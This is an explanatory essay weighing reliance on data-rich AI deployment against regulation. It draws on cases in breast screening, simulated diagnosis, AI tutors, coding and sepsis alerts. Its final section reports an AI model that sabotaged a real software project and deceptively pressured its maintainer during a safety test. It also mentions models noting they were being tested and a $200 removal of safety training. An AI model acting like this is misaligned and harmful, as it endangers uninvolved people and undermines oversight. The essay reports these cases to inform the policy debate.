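Halving ρ makes a sample worth four times as much, whereas doubling the size of a 1% sample makes it worth only about twice as much. However, nobody can calculate ρ from the sample alone, because the sample contains no information about the people it missed. Meng could estimate it only because the election provided the true vote shares. In *Data Quantity, Quality, and Privacy*, Meng also cites large surveys that had the same problem and overestimated COVID-19 vaccination in the United States.

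This result applies to estimates of averages, not to AI models in general. Meng leaves predictions about individuals, which he considers a harder problem, to a later paper. A model trained mostly on patients in large cities might work very well for another such patient, even though its data would give a poor estimate of the nation's average health. The formula is even less relevant to retrieval, because a model that looks up the rate of Child Benefit needs the right page, not a representative sample of pages. But it applies directly when a government uses AI to estimate, for example, how many households can't pay their energy bills. For other uses, it's still a good reason to ask who is missing from a dataset and why.

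### The argument in five steps

The full case for relying on data-rich AI has four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI can deliver large benefits now.
2. A lack of good data and slow adoption hold those benefits back.
3. Wide use reveals faults, and developers then correct them.
4. Debating regulation takes time and deters adoption.
5. So effort should go into data and deployment instead of regulation.

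Researchers can test the four premises with trials, adoption surveys and records of incidents, but the conclusion also needs a value judgement. Someone could accept all four premises and still want regulation because they think even a small risk of catastrophe matters more than the benefits of faster adoption. The conclusion also assumes that a country can't both regulate advanced AI and rely on data-rich AI.

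People who run public data programmes mostly defend the second premise, while opponents of advance approval mostly defend the first and fourth. It would be unfair to attribute the whole argument to someone who holds only part of it.

### Benefits now and benefits later

*Counterpoint*, a 2018 article in the computer science magazine *Communications of the ACM*, is one of the clearest defences of the first premise. It recommends "permissionless innovation", under which companies try new things without asking and the authorities step in afterwards. Some of the benefits it describes were already available, such as software that helped doctors with diagnosis or made restaurant photos searchable, but its most impressive numbers were projections. It suggests that driverless cars could cut road deaths by up to 90%. About 40,000 people a year were dying on American roads at the time, so the potential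 reduction is a strong reason to develop driverless cars, but the benefit was not yet available in 2018.

The article supports much of the argument for relying on data-rich AI, but it doesn't argue for better data, and it accepts that "killer robots" and existential threats may need more control.

The US government's Genesis Mission is a much larger commitment to both AI and data. *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), an executive order, requires the Department of Energy to build a platform that uses federal scientific datasets to train models for particular sciences, along with agents that test hypotheses and automate research. The aim is to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026).

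In its first year the mission selected 297 projects. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026) describes 12 that will share $159 million. One will expand a database of RNA structures fivefold, so that models trained on it can help engineer hardier crops. Another will build a virtual copy of an experimental fusion device to let engineers try out settings on a computer first.

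The number of projects doesn't show how much they have achieved. Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026) reports that Darío Gil, who runs the mission, would judge it partly by whether it creates frontier models tailored to science. New models are easier to count than discoveries, but they are less valuable if they don't lead to any. The executive order requires annual reports on measurable scientific advances, which should be more informative.

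The cost is also unclear. Scientific American's *U.S. Launches Apollo-Style Mission to Harness AI and Big Data* notes that the order set no budget and came during large cuts to research grants. Gil has disputed reports that his office is diverting research money to Genesis. If the reports are right, the gains from AI would have to exceed what the other research would have produced for the diversion to be worthwhile.

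The founding order for Genesis states no position on whether governments should regulate frontier models, though people who want less regulation are sometimes tempted to use Genesis as an example. The order also requires the department to vet outside users and write strict rules for access to data.

### Public data programmes

Britain provides good evidence for the second premise, that a lack of good data holds AI back. In *Governing in the Age of AI*, a joint report from the Tony Blair Institute and The Entrepreneurs Network, Johnson and Refsum (2025) describe the country's data infrastructure as fragmented and call for a National Data Library to fix it. The OECD's *UK National Data Library (NDL)* (2026) reports that the government had announced such a library the month before, on the advice of the entrepreneur Matt Clifford. The government launched the library in June 2026 with more than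 £100 million in funding, according to Global Government Forum's *UK launches National Data Library with early years kickstarter project* (2026).

The UK government's *National Data Library* (2026) lists some early projects. One will explore whether linking records of earnings, benefits and energy use could identify households that need help with their bills. Another will prepare official legal data for AI systems that advise small businesses, which lose an estimated £13.6 billion a year by not dealing with legal problems. A separate health data service, with up to £600 million from the government and the Wellcome Trust, is due to begin work by December 2026 but won't be fully operational until December 2030.

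The Open Data Institute's *Prototyping an AI-ready National Data Library* shows that a basic version of the library is easy to build, although cleaning up the underlying data was much harder. The prototype combines more than 100,000 files from six public sources. In one test, an AI agent used official data on electric car chargers and transcripts of parliamentary debates to write a short report on rural business opportunities in under a minute.

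By October 2026 the official library had published over 70 pages of selected data and removed more than 60,000 broken links, according to *The National Data Library roadmap* (2026). The number of broken links shows how badly the data needed this work. The work also suggests a problem for the fourth premise. Missing descriptions, dead links and inconsistent date formats have little to do with AI regulation, so repealing every AI law wouldn't fix them.

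Fixing these problems may take more rules. The roadmap puts mandatory standards across government outside the library's scope, so departments can keep publishing data in incompatible formats. Someone with authority over them may eventually have to order them to stop.

Good data can also be valuable without much AI. The government credits a shared map of underground pipes and cables with over £400 million of economic growth a year. Builders can check the map for gas mains before they dig, without using a frontier model.

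Larry Ellison, co-founder of the database company Oracle, told a conference in Dubai in 2025 that governments should "unify all of the national data", including health records and genomes, so that an AI model could answer any question about it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Larry Ellison wants the U.S. to ‘unify all the national data’*, reports his complaint that a country's data may be spread across 3,000 separate databases.

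Ellison is right that fragmentation makes public data harder to use. But unifying health records doesn't add the people who never see a doctor, and if those people are unusually healthy or poor, Meng's ρ still won't be zero. A single database would also be a very attractive target for hackers. Linking particular datasets for particular purposes, as the British projects plan to do, gives up some of the benefits but carries much less risk.

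### How use can reveal faults

Simple arithmetic supports the third premise. Suppose a fault appears once in 100,000 uses. A developer that runs 1,000 test cases before release has only about a 1% chance of seeing it, while a million uses by the public would produce it about ten times. No affordable test can match the variety of things that millions of people try.

This improves the system only if someone notices and reports the fault and the developer fixes it. If users report one failure in ten, a fault must cause about ten failures, on average, before the developer hears of it. People notice when a chatbot gives the wrong opening hours for a shop, but a job applicant rarely learns that software ranked her too low. The premise is therefore most plausible for frequent, visible and fairly harmless mistakes.

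*Counterpoint* offers this argument only limited support. It relies on lawsuits, consumer protection, competition and changing social norms to deal with faulty algorithms. These give companies a reason to correct faults, but they don't show how often companies find those faults.

### Whether regulation gets in the way

The fourth premise claims both that debate takes time and that people would otherwise spend that time on work such as repairing broken links. The first claim is true, but senators who stopped discussing licences would not do that work instead. The competition for people's time is more serious inside governments, where AI experts are scarce and the same person might either test frontier models or help a hospital use one.

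The second claim, that rules deter adoption, is stronger. The British team that spent more than a year on privacy notices could have spent that time analysing consultations. *Counterpoint* cites a model from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, in which delaying driverless cars by 5% causes 15,500 more deaths. That estimate depends on the cars being as safe as their supporters hope. The privacy example is real, but it concerns data protection law, which would still apply if Congress and the EU passed no more rules on frontier models.

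Rules can also make people more willing to share data or buy a product. A patient may agree to share her records only because the law limits who can see them. To test the fourth premise properly, researchers would need to compare adoption under different rules, counting both the projects that the rules stopped and those that went ahead because people trusted the rules.

Some people who accept the need for better data still favour regulation. An opinion article on Fox News calls for data to be a common utility that is easy to find and reuse, and also for a UN agency for data and AI, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. These aims are compatible. If data is as important as energy, a government might reasonably want both more of it and more control over it.

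### Who stands to profit

Oracle has a lot to gain from unified national data, because it sells databases and the computing services that run them. It has earned £1.1 billion from the British public sector since the start of 2022, according to Lighthouse Reports (2025). The New Statesman reported that Ellison's foundation has also given or pledged at least £257 million to the Tony Blair Institute since 2021. The institute's case for a National Data Library could still be right, and the Open Data Institute's tests support its complaint about fragmented data. But a government should be more careful when the same advocates recommend how to build the library, who should run it, or which companies should get access.

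AI developers have a similar interest. Acemoglu argues that companies dominate the industry mainly by having more data than their competitors. A dataset that anyone can download could help small companies catch up, whereas an exclusive contract would help the company that wins it.

The Genesis Mission will face this problem too. The order that created it requires the Energy Department to work with companies and write policies on who owns the resulting inventions. If taxpayers fund the data and a company keeps the patents, the public might have to pay for the data and then again for the inventions, even if AI delivers everything its advocates promise.

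## What AI built on good data has achieved and where it has failed

The argument for relying on data-rich AI rests on the premise that AI can deliver large benefits now. Researchers have tested AI systems in hospitals, schools and software companies, and the results ranged from clear gains to clear harm.

It also matters whether a gain comes from good data. Nobody could build software that reads mammograms without a large collection of mammograms and records of which women turned out to have cancer. But a chatbot may diagnose well simply because it is a very capable general model. That would be a good reason to let doctors use it, but not to spend public money on cleaning up health records.

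### Breast screening in Sweden

Swedish women aged 40 to 74 are regularly invited to breast screening, and two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Radiologists are scarce, and most scans show nothing wrong. In the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, researchers randomly divided nearly 106,000 women into two groups to test whether software could safely reduce radiologists' reading workload.

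In the AI group, software scored each scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read scans scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The software also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists decided which women to call back. In the other group, two radiologists read every scan without AI.

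The researchers followed every woman for two years and published their final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (January 2026).

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000 women) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000 women) |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

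Interval cancers are those diagnosed between a clear scan and the next screening. Sensitivity is the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that screening caught. In the AI group, screening caught 338 cancers and there were 82 interval cancers, so sensitivity was 338 ÷ (338 + 82) ≈ 80.5%. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared. Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

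The 12% fall in interval cancers was not statistically significant, as *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* points out. The groups had 82 and 93 cases, a gap of 11, and if AI had made no difference, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about √(82 + 93) ≈ 13. The trial did meet its main aim, which was to show that AI-supported reading wasn't worse than the usual method by more than a set margin.

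It's also unclear how much good the extra detection did. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers but led to only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 65 would probably have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. The expert panel thinks most of the extra cancers were worth finding, because they were small and invasive but hadn't reached the lymph nodes. That's reasonable, but nobody has yet shown that screening with AI reduces deaths.

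Even on the most cautious interpretation, Swedish hospitals can keep the quality of their screening with a little over half of the reading work. That is a large benefit, and many Swedish regions have already started using the method.

The gain comes from specific data. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the software, Transpara, as a convolutional neural network, a type of model that suits images. It reads mammograms and can't do general tasks such as writing a letter. Newer versions don't improve on everything. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, researchers in Norway compared two versions on past scans. The newer one gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%, but to only 44.5% of interval cancers, against 45.0% for the older version. The researchers suspect that AI working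 alone may be close to its maximum accuracy, and that the remaining problem is how best to combine it with radiologists.

Results from ordinary practice are similar. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* covers more than 460,000 women in Germany. Radiologists who used a different AI product found about 18% more cancers, but they chose when to use it, so the comparison is weaker than in a randomised trial.

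European law requires software like Transpara to carry a CE mark, which shows that it meets safety rules for medical devices. Researchers at Lund University chose to run a trial with 106,000 women, which the law didn't require. They used public and charitable money and checked for harm along the way. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the results for the first 80,033 women. Radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it, and the false alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups.

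### Diagnosis in simulated cases

In 2026, Microsoft's MAI-DxO system diagnosed very hard medical cases more than twice as accurately as physicians. But the cases were simulated, so no patient's treatment depended on the answers.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes the simulation, which uses 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The physician or AI system reads a summary of two or three sentences, then asks questions and orders tests before settling on one diagnosis. A language model with the full case file acts as gatekeeper, revealing findings only when asked. For tests the real doctors never ran, it invents plausible results. Another model grades the diagnosis, and the simulation adds up the estimated cost of the tests.

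Microsoft published the later version of this work in *Science* in October 2026. MAI-DxO got 83% of the hard cases right, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians got 36% right with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%.

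The comparison is somewhat unfair to the physicians, who were generalists working alone. In a hospital they would send a puzzling patient to a specialist. The hard cases in the 2025 version also included no healthy patients, so Nori and colleagues couldn't measure false alarms. A system that flags a rare disease in every tired patient will order many useless and sometimes risky tests. The emergency cases make the 2026 results more relevant to ordinary medicine, but they are still simulations.

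Most of the accuracy of Microsoft's MAI-DxO comes from the general capability of its underlying model, OpenAI's o3. In the 2025 tests, o3 correctly diagnosed 78.6% of the hard cases with only a short prompt, at an estimated $7,850 in tests per case. MAI-DxO used o3 without further training and had it play a panel of five doctors, including one who argued against the leading diagnosis and one who looked for cheaper tests. That raised accuracy to 81.9% and cut the cost to $4,735.

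In one case, a hospital patient being treated for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. On its own, o3 identified a reaction to antibiotics as the likely problem, ordered a brain scan and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. The panel's first question was whether the patient had swallowed any sanitiser, and it reached the right diagnosis for $795. The right diagnosis therefore depended on data about the individual patient, which Microsoft could get without a national health database.

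Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes a study closer to real practice. Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston gave an OpenAI model the records of 76 patients whom the hospital's emergency department had already treated. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that the model's diagnosis at the first assessment was right or nearly right for 67% of patients, compared with 55% for physicians, a difference of nine patients. The model worked only from text, so the study did not test whether it could recognize that a patient looked ill.

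Researchers at Mass General Brigham tested 21 general-purpose AI models on 29 standard cases, and every model reached the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time. Doctors need the most help earlier, when there is still little evidence, but Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* reports that the models did badly at listing the conditions to consider at that stage.

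Microsoft tested MAI-DxO voluntarily. It next plans to test the system on patients in Beth Israel's emergency waiting rooms but has not given a start date (Lapid, 2026, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*). Until that test is done, the existing study is good evidence that AI can diagnose but weak evidence that patients would be healthier if hospitals bought the system.

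### AI tutors

Education researchers usually measure gains in standard deviations, which describe how widely students' scores are spread. A gain of 0.26 standard deviations moves a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile.

In *Teaching with Gemini*, Google's LearnLM Team and Fab AI (2026) report that gain from a trial of a Gemini tutoring feature in Sierra Leone. They enrolled 1,763 students in 48 maths classes at 12 schools and randomly chose half of the classes to use Gemini in half of their lessons for eight weeks. The teacher introduced the topic, pairs of students worked through it with Gemini on a shared device, and the class then discussed what they had learned. The AEA RCT Registry, a public register of trials, lists 1,637 students in the final results.

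The true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.49 standard deviations, and it went mainly to students who were already good at maths. Each extra standard deviation of prior skill added 0.195 to the gain, so a student one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45, while a student one below gained only about 0.06. The trial can't isolate the AI's effect, because the Gemini classes also got devices, pair work and a new lesson structure. Google's team calls the teachers' contribution essential.

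Google was testing its own product, which is a reason for caution. But it published its analysis plan in advance and hired an outside firm, Oxford MeasurEd, to write and administer the tests. Sierra Leone's ethics committee and education ministry had to approve the trial, though neither required Google to run it.

The results from Tennessee were much smaller. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) followed students in 18 middle schools for two years. They randomly assigned one or two grades in each school to use Khan Academy, a website with lessons and exercises, and its AI tutor, Khanmigo, during remedial maths sessions that were already required. The other grades had their usual remedial lessons, often with other practice software. Assignment to the programme raised scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year.

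Those gains are roughly the same as Khan Academy achieves without an AI tutor. The software does rely on specific data, because it chooses exercises based on each student's latest test scores. Khanmigo added a capable general model, and most students ignored it. The typical student messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake, and only 14.5% of all messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Philip Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that a keen student could use the technology as a good tutor, but that "most students don't use it that way".

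In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, stresses a higher figure, the estimated gain of 0.14 standard deviations from a full year of active participation. That figure is useful for a school that can keep its students in the programme. The lower one is a better guide to what a district would get by introducing it, since some students always leave or miss sessions. At about $15 per student per year, even the lower gain may be good value.

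An AI tutor seems to have done harm at one American university. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied courses with 30 instructors and found that access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations among sections of the same course. But in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), classes whose instructors had designed their own AI tools gained 0.32 standard deviations, mostly on supervised pen-and-paper exams.

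The design of the tutor may explain part of the difference. Oreopoulos and Low describe an earlier experiment in which high school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse on a later exam without it. Students whose version gave only tutor-style guidance did not do worse. But restricting access doesn't always help. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) gave some university students a tutor from the start and made others read by themselves first. Across 334 students, a tutor raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations on average, and those who had it from the start did better than those who had to wait.

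AI tutors can teach. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned students from a wide range of subjects to AI tutors, human tutors or no tutor. The AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains on material from the GRE, a graduate school entrance exam. The difficulty is getting ordinary students to use a tutor for learning, and better data does little to solve this.

### More code, a little more software

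Programmers have adopted AI faster than almost anyone, so their work should show large productivity gains if slow adoption is the main obstacle. Demirer, Musolff and Yang measured AI's effect at several stages of software production. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) reports that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match.

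At the top of that range, coding activity rose to 2.8 times its earlier level and releases rose to 1.3 times theirs, so each unit of activity produced about 46% as many releases as before (1.3 ÷ 2.8). Someone still has to decide what to build, review the code, test it and fix what breaks, so a company that speeds up only the writing of code will soon be held up by these other steps.

An extra 30% is still a big gain for an industry as large as software. Counting releases may understate the gain, because a company can improve its internal tools without releasing anything. But a manager who measured only lines of code would have overestimated the benefit several times over. As with diagnosis, most of the gain comes from general capability, though a coding agent works better when it can read the company's existing code.

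### A sepsis warning in a new hospital

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It can kill within days, but early antibiotics save lives. Epic, the largest American supplier of electronic health records, built a model to alert hospitals to patients who were developing it. The company trained the model on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, a large dataset by most standards. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model, but few published evidence of how well it worked.

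*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on the records of 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, about 6.6% of which involved sepsis. A common score for such a model is the chance that it ranks a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, so a coin flip would score 50%. The model scored 63% at Michigan, compared with the 76% to 83% that Epic had reported.

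At the alert level the hospital used, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. It caught only 183 patients with sepsis, or 7%, whom doctors had not already treated in time. Most alerts were also false. The model caught 33% of stays with sepsis and wrongly flagged 17% of the others, so the share of flagged stays that really involved sepsis was

(0.33 × 0.066) ÷ (0.33 × 0.066 + 0.17 × 0.934) ≈ 12%.

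A doctor would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis, and doctors who get that many false alarms learn to ignore them.

A change of setting can affect how well a model works, even if its error rates stay the same. By the same calculation, about 33% of alerts would be correct in an intensive care unit where 20% of patients had sepsis. Error rates can also change. Suppose one hospital orders a certain blood test for everyone and another orders it only when a doctor suspects sepsis. The presence of the test in a patient's record is a sign of suspected sepsis only at the second hospital, so a model trained on records from the first will give it the wrong weight there.

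COVID-19 changed conditions in hospitals that had used the model for years. Wong and colleagues found in a separate study of 24 hospitals that the share of patients who triggered alerts rose from 9% to 21% in the weeks after COVID-19 arrived, mostly because COVID-19 patients can look like sepsis patients. Michigan turned off its alerts in April 2020.

Epic's model had another fault besides the changed setting. Its original definition of sepsis relied partly on when doctors began treatment, and it used antibiotic orders as an input, so it could "predict" sepsis by picking up signs that a doctor already suspected it. Kamran and colleagues (2024) tested this at Michigan in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. The model scored 87% when they included predictions from the patient's whole stay, but 62% when they counted only those made before the patient met the criteria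 for sepsis. Before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, it scored 53%, hardly better than chance.

Epic revised the model in 2022 to use a more standard definition of sepsis and rely less on antibiotic orders. It also advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had never reviewed the original model, said in guidance that September that software that raises sepsis alarms is a medical device. In 2024 the FDA authorised its first AI sepsis tool, which was made by another company.

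### Cost as a stand-in for need

Many American hospitals and insurers run programmes that give the sickest patients extra nurses and appointments. Places are limited, so they use software to choose patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined a leading algorithm of this kind. By an industry estimate, such algorithms then covered about 200 million Americans a year.

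The researchers had records for about 6,000 Black and 43,500 white patients at a large teaching hospital, including each patient's risk score and later health. Among patients whose scores were just high enough for automatic entry into an extra-care program, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. If equally sick patients had had an equal chance of entry, Black patients would have made up 46.5% of those admitted automatically, instead of 17.7%.

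The algorithm didn't use race. It predicted how much each patient would cost the next year about equally well for Black and white patients. But American hospitals and insurers spend less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because Black patients have more trouble getting care. In this hospital, the difference was about $1,800 per patient a year.

An invented example shows why more data would not have helped. Suppose a patient's need for care is a number, and spending equals need for white patients but only 80% of need for Black patients. A model with unlimited data will learn this pattern perfectly, so it will give a white patient with a need of 10 a score of 10 and an equally sick Black patient a score of 8. A Black patient must have a need of 12.5 (10 ÷ 0.8) to score 10. More records would only bring a model's scores closer to these wrong ones. Meng's formula describes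 a different problem, which is error caused by who is missing from the data. Here, a complete record of every patient would give the same result.

Obermeyer and colleagues worked with the developer to change the target from cost alone to a combination of health and cost, which cut the bias by 84% using data the company already had. Cost would have been a good target for an insurer planning next year's budget, but it was a bad one for hospitals deciding who needed help.

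Nobody had required the algorithm to be tested for discrimination before it went into use. Within days of the study's publication, New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth, the developer's parent company, and asked it to prove that the algorithm wasn't discriminatory or stop using it. In 2024 the federal health department issued a rule requiring hospitals and insurers to try to identify and reduce discrimination from such tools.

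### What separates the successes from the failures

The Swedish researchers measured whether screening did its job, which is to find cancer in time without frightening healthy women. The hospitals that bought the cost algorithm could have confirmed that it predicted costs accurately without learning that it was passing over sick patients. Coding activity, the number of students who open an AI tutor, and the number of alerts a hospital sends are also misleading measures, though less seriously so.

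The MASAI result is strong evidence for Swedish hospitals, but a country with younger patients, different scanners or only one radiologist reading each scan should run its own test first. Epic's model shows that a very large dataset from elsewhere is not enough without local testing. A hospital would have learned more about its own alerts from a few thousand recent local records than from another million from the original three health systems.

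A good model can also fail if people use it badly. In Sweden, the software changed a job that radiologists already did, and they had a clear rule for each score. In Tennessee, students had to decide to ask for help, and they mostly didn't. Adams and colleagues (2022) found a similar pattern with a different sepsis system at five hospitals. Patients whose doctors confirmed an alert within three hours were about 19% less likely to die in hospital than those whose doctors took longer. The comparison was not randomised, and wards that respond quickly may give better care in other ways.

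How doctors use AI can cause harm even when the AI works. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish doctors who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. When the same doctors worked without it, they found growths in 22% of patients, down from 28% before they started using AI. The study was observational, so other changes may have contributed, but a hospital that relies on AI should probably make its doctors practise without it.

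The clearest success and the two clearest failures all resulted from specific data. No regulator required any of the tests in the table, and some were done long after the software was in wide use.

| System | Main source of its ability | Who tested it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish breast screening | Specific data | University researchers with public and charitable money | Before most Swedish regions adopted it |
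| Microsoft's MAI-DxO | General capability | Microsoft | Before use on patients |
| Gemini in Sierra Leone | General capability, with teachers' lesson plans | Google and Fab AI | After Gemini's public release |
| Khan Academy with Khanmigo | Students' test scores for the exercises, general capability for the tutor | Independent economists and a school district | After Khanmigo's launch |
| Epic's sepsis model | Specific data | Researchers at a hospital that used it | After hundreds of hospitals had adopted it |
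| Health-risk algorithm | Specific data with the wrong target | Independent researchers | After use on millions of patients |

The tests of the two failed systems depended on luck. Michigan's hospital has its own statisticians and treats thousands of sepsis patients, and Obermeyer's team happened to get access to risk scores that are usually secret. Even if a small hospital with 50 sepsis cases a year had someone to do the work, its estimate of the share that Epic's model catches would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

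## Whether deployment can take the place of regulation

AI has already helped in areas such as breast screening in Sweden, and better data could extend those benefits elsewhere. These benefits don't mean that a country can skip regulating advanced AI. Antibiotics save many lives, but each unnecessary course helps bacteria become resistant, and the people who suffer may never have taken the drug. Most rich countries want sick people to have antibiotics but still require a prescription.

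To justify relying on deployment instead of regulation because deployment does good, someone would have to show that it achieves what regulation would, or that a country can't have both. Governance scholars have four main objections, and each has a serious reply.

### Benefits to users and harms to others

Suppose an AI agent saves 10 million users $50 a year each, and criminals use the same agent to steal $100 million from people who have never used it. The benefit is $500 million, five times the harm, but the victims get none of it. If a $20 million safeguard would prevent the thefts, society would gain $80 million by adding it, regardless of the agent's total benefit. Yet the developer may not pay for the safeguard, because its customers aren't the ones losing money.

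In *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Arbel, Tokson and Lin accept that capable AI may bring enormous benefits, but argue that without guardrails those benefits may never arrive, or may go to a few people while everyone else bears the risks. They want governments to regulate AI as a technology, starting with research and development, as well as its separate uses.

The best reply is that wide deployment also protects people who don't use AI. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue this in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight Institute published in April 2025. Defenders can use AI to find weaknesses in their own systems before attackers do, and fix them. Google, for example, has added language models to its tools for finding bugs in open-source software. If AI helps banks stop more fraud than it helps criminals commit, people who don't use AI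 benefit too.

Deploying AI may well improve defences in banking, where the defenders have money and staff. It's less likely to do so for a small hospital, or for a volunteer who maintains free software at weekends. Better defences also don't make anyone pay for the damage from attacks that still succeed.

### When the first failure is severe

Learning from use works when early mistakes do little harm. A bank whose chatbot quotes the wrong interest rate can apologise and correct the error. If a model's first serious failure is an attack on a power grid in winter, people will have died before anyone can learn from it.

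Lawsuits have the same weakness. Sharma and Rozenshtein (2024), in *Regulatory Approaches to AI Liability*, point out that anyone suing in an American civil court must show a concrete injury, whereas an agency can investigate a risk that hasn't hurt anyone yet. They don't think agencies always do this well, because many are short of money, struggle to hire AI experts and change direction after elections.

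Narayanan and Kapoor reply that nobody puts an untested system in charge of a power grid. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owner would shut it down and redesign it long before giving it more important work. Severe failures also often have milder versions. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a warning about what a more capable agent might do.

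This describes a careful buyer well, but the models that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test, not working for a buyer, and one of them had never been released. The reply also holds only if a system that behaves well when little is at stake will behave well when a lot is. The Knight Institute essay acknowledges that leading models have already shown some deception, and calls this an important engineering problem. Even if that's right, a developer in a hurry may release a model before solving the problem.

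### What training data can teach a model about behaviour

Good data makes a model more accurate but doesn't necessarily make it behave well. A model trained on a million medical records can learn to recognise sepsis without learning to flag uncertain diagnoses. Developers therefore also train models on text about how to behave, with mixed results.

The encouraging evidence comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), in which Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic experimented on the company's older Claude models. When they trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on documents about Claude's principles also helped, as did training on stories of AI systems behaving well. But training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its test score without improving its results on separate audits.

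Seven months later, Jack Lindsey was more pessimistic. Writing for Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, he said in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character had often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two findings are compatible, because the right data can change how a model behaves in unfamiliar situations but doesn't do so reliably.

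In a July 2026 test, the UK AI Security Institute gave a capable Anthropic model internet access and switched off its cybersecurity safeguards. The model then tried to undermine the integrity of a real software project and used deception to pressure its maintainer. The institute says that no harm resulted. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes replays of the scenario in which the institute told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. The model attacked just as often, although when asked separately it often said that attacking would be harmful.

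So the model could identify the harm and attacked anyway, which makes it doubtful that more information about harm would have stopped it. Newer Claude models attacked less in the same scenario. Their outputs also mentioned more often that they were being tested, so it's hard to know how they would act if they believed the situation was real.

A defender of deployment can fairly say that no law would have made the model behave better, since only researchers can improve its training. A regulator could still require a developer to test its models in situations unlike their training and report the results.

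Narayanan and Kapoor give a more radical reply, that we should stop relying on the model to behave well. A model that writes a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish marketing from fraud, because that depends on what the sender does with the email. They would put the main defences where the damage would occur, in email filters, browser warnings and staff training.

Arbel and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers took a downloadable model that had cost Meta an estimated $5 million to train and removed its safeguards for about $200. The model then answered dangerous questions about a pandemic virus that it had previously refused to answer. Once a model's weights are public, a person with some skill and about $200 can undo its safety training. This counts against relying on good training data, and also against regulation that only checks how a model behaves at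 release.

### Rules that help people use AI

The fourth objection is that deployment itself needs public rules. The Knight Institute essay gives two American examples. A 2000 law made electronic signatures legally valid, which helped people trust online transactions. And a business that wanted to photograph roofs from the air couldn't be sure what was legal until 2016, when the Federal Aviation Administration set clear rules for small drones. The number of registered drones and certified pilots then rose quickly.

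Access to data can require regulation too. News organisations hesitate to let AI companies use their articles, partly because a single publisher has little bargaining power against a company such as Google. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that a regulator oversee compulsory negotiations. If these produced fair prices, chatbots would get more reliable news and publishers would get paid.

The Knight Institute's *The Democratic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* warns that if democracies don't work out how to regulate AI in practice, private corporate bodies will probably govern it instead. Its example is the board that Facebook created to review decisions about what users may post. Users can't vote out such a board, though it may still decide wisely.

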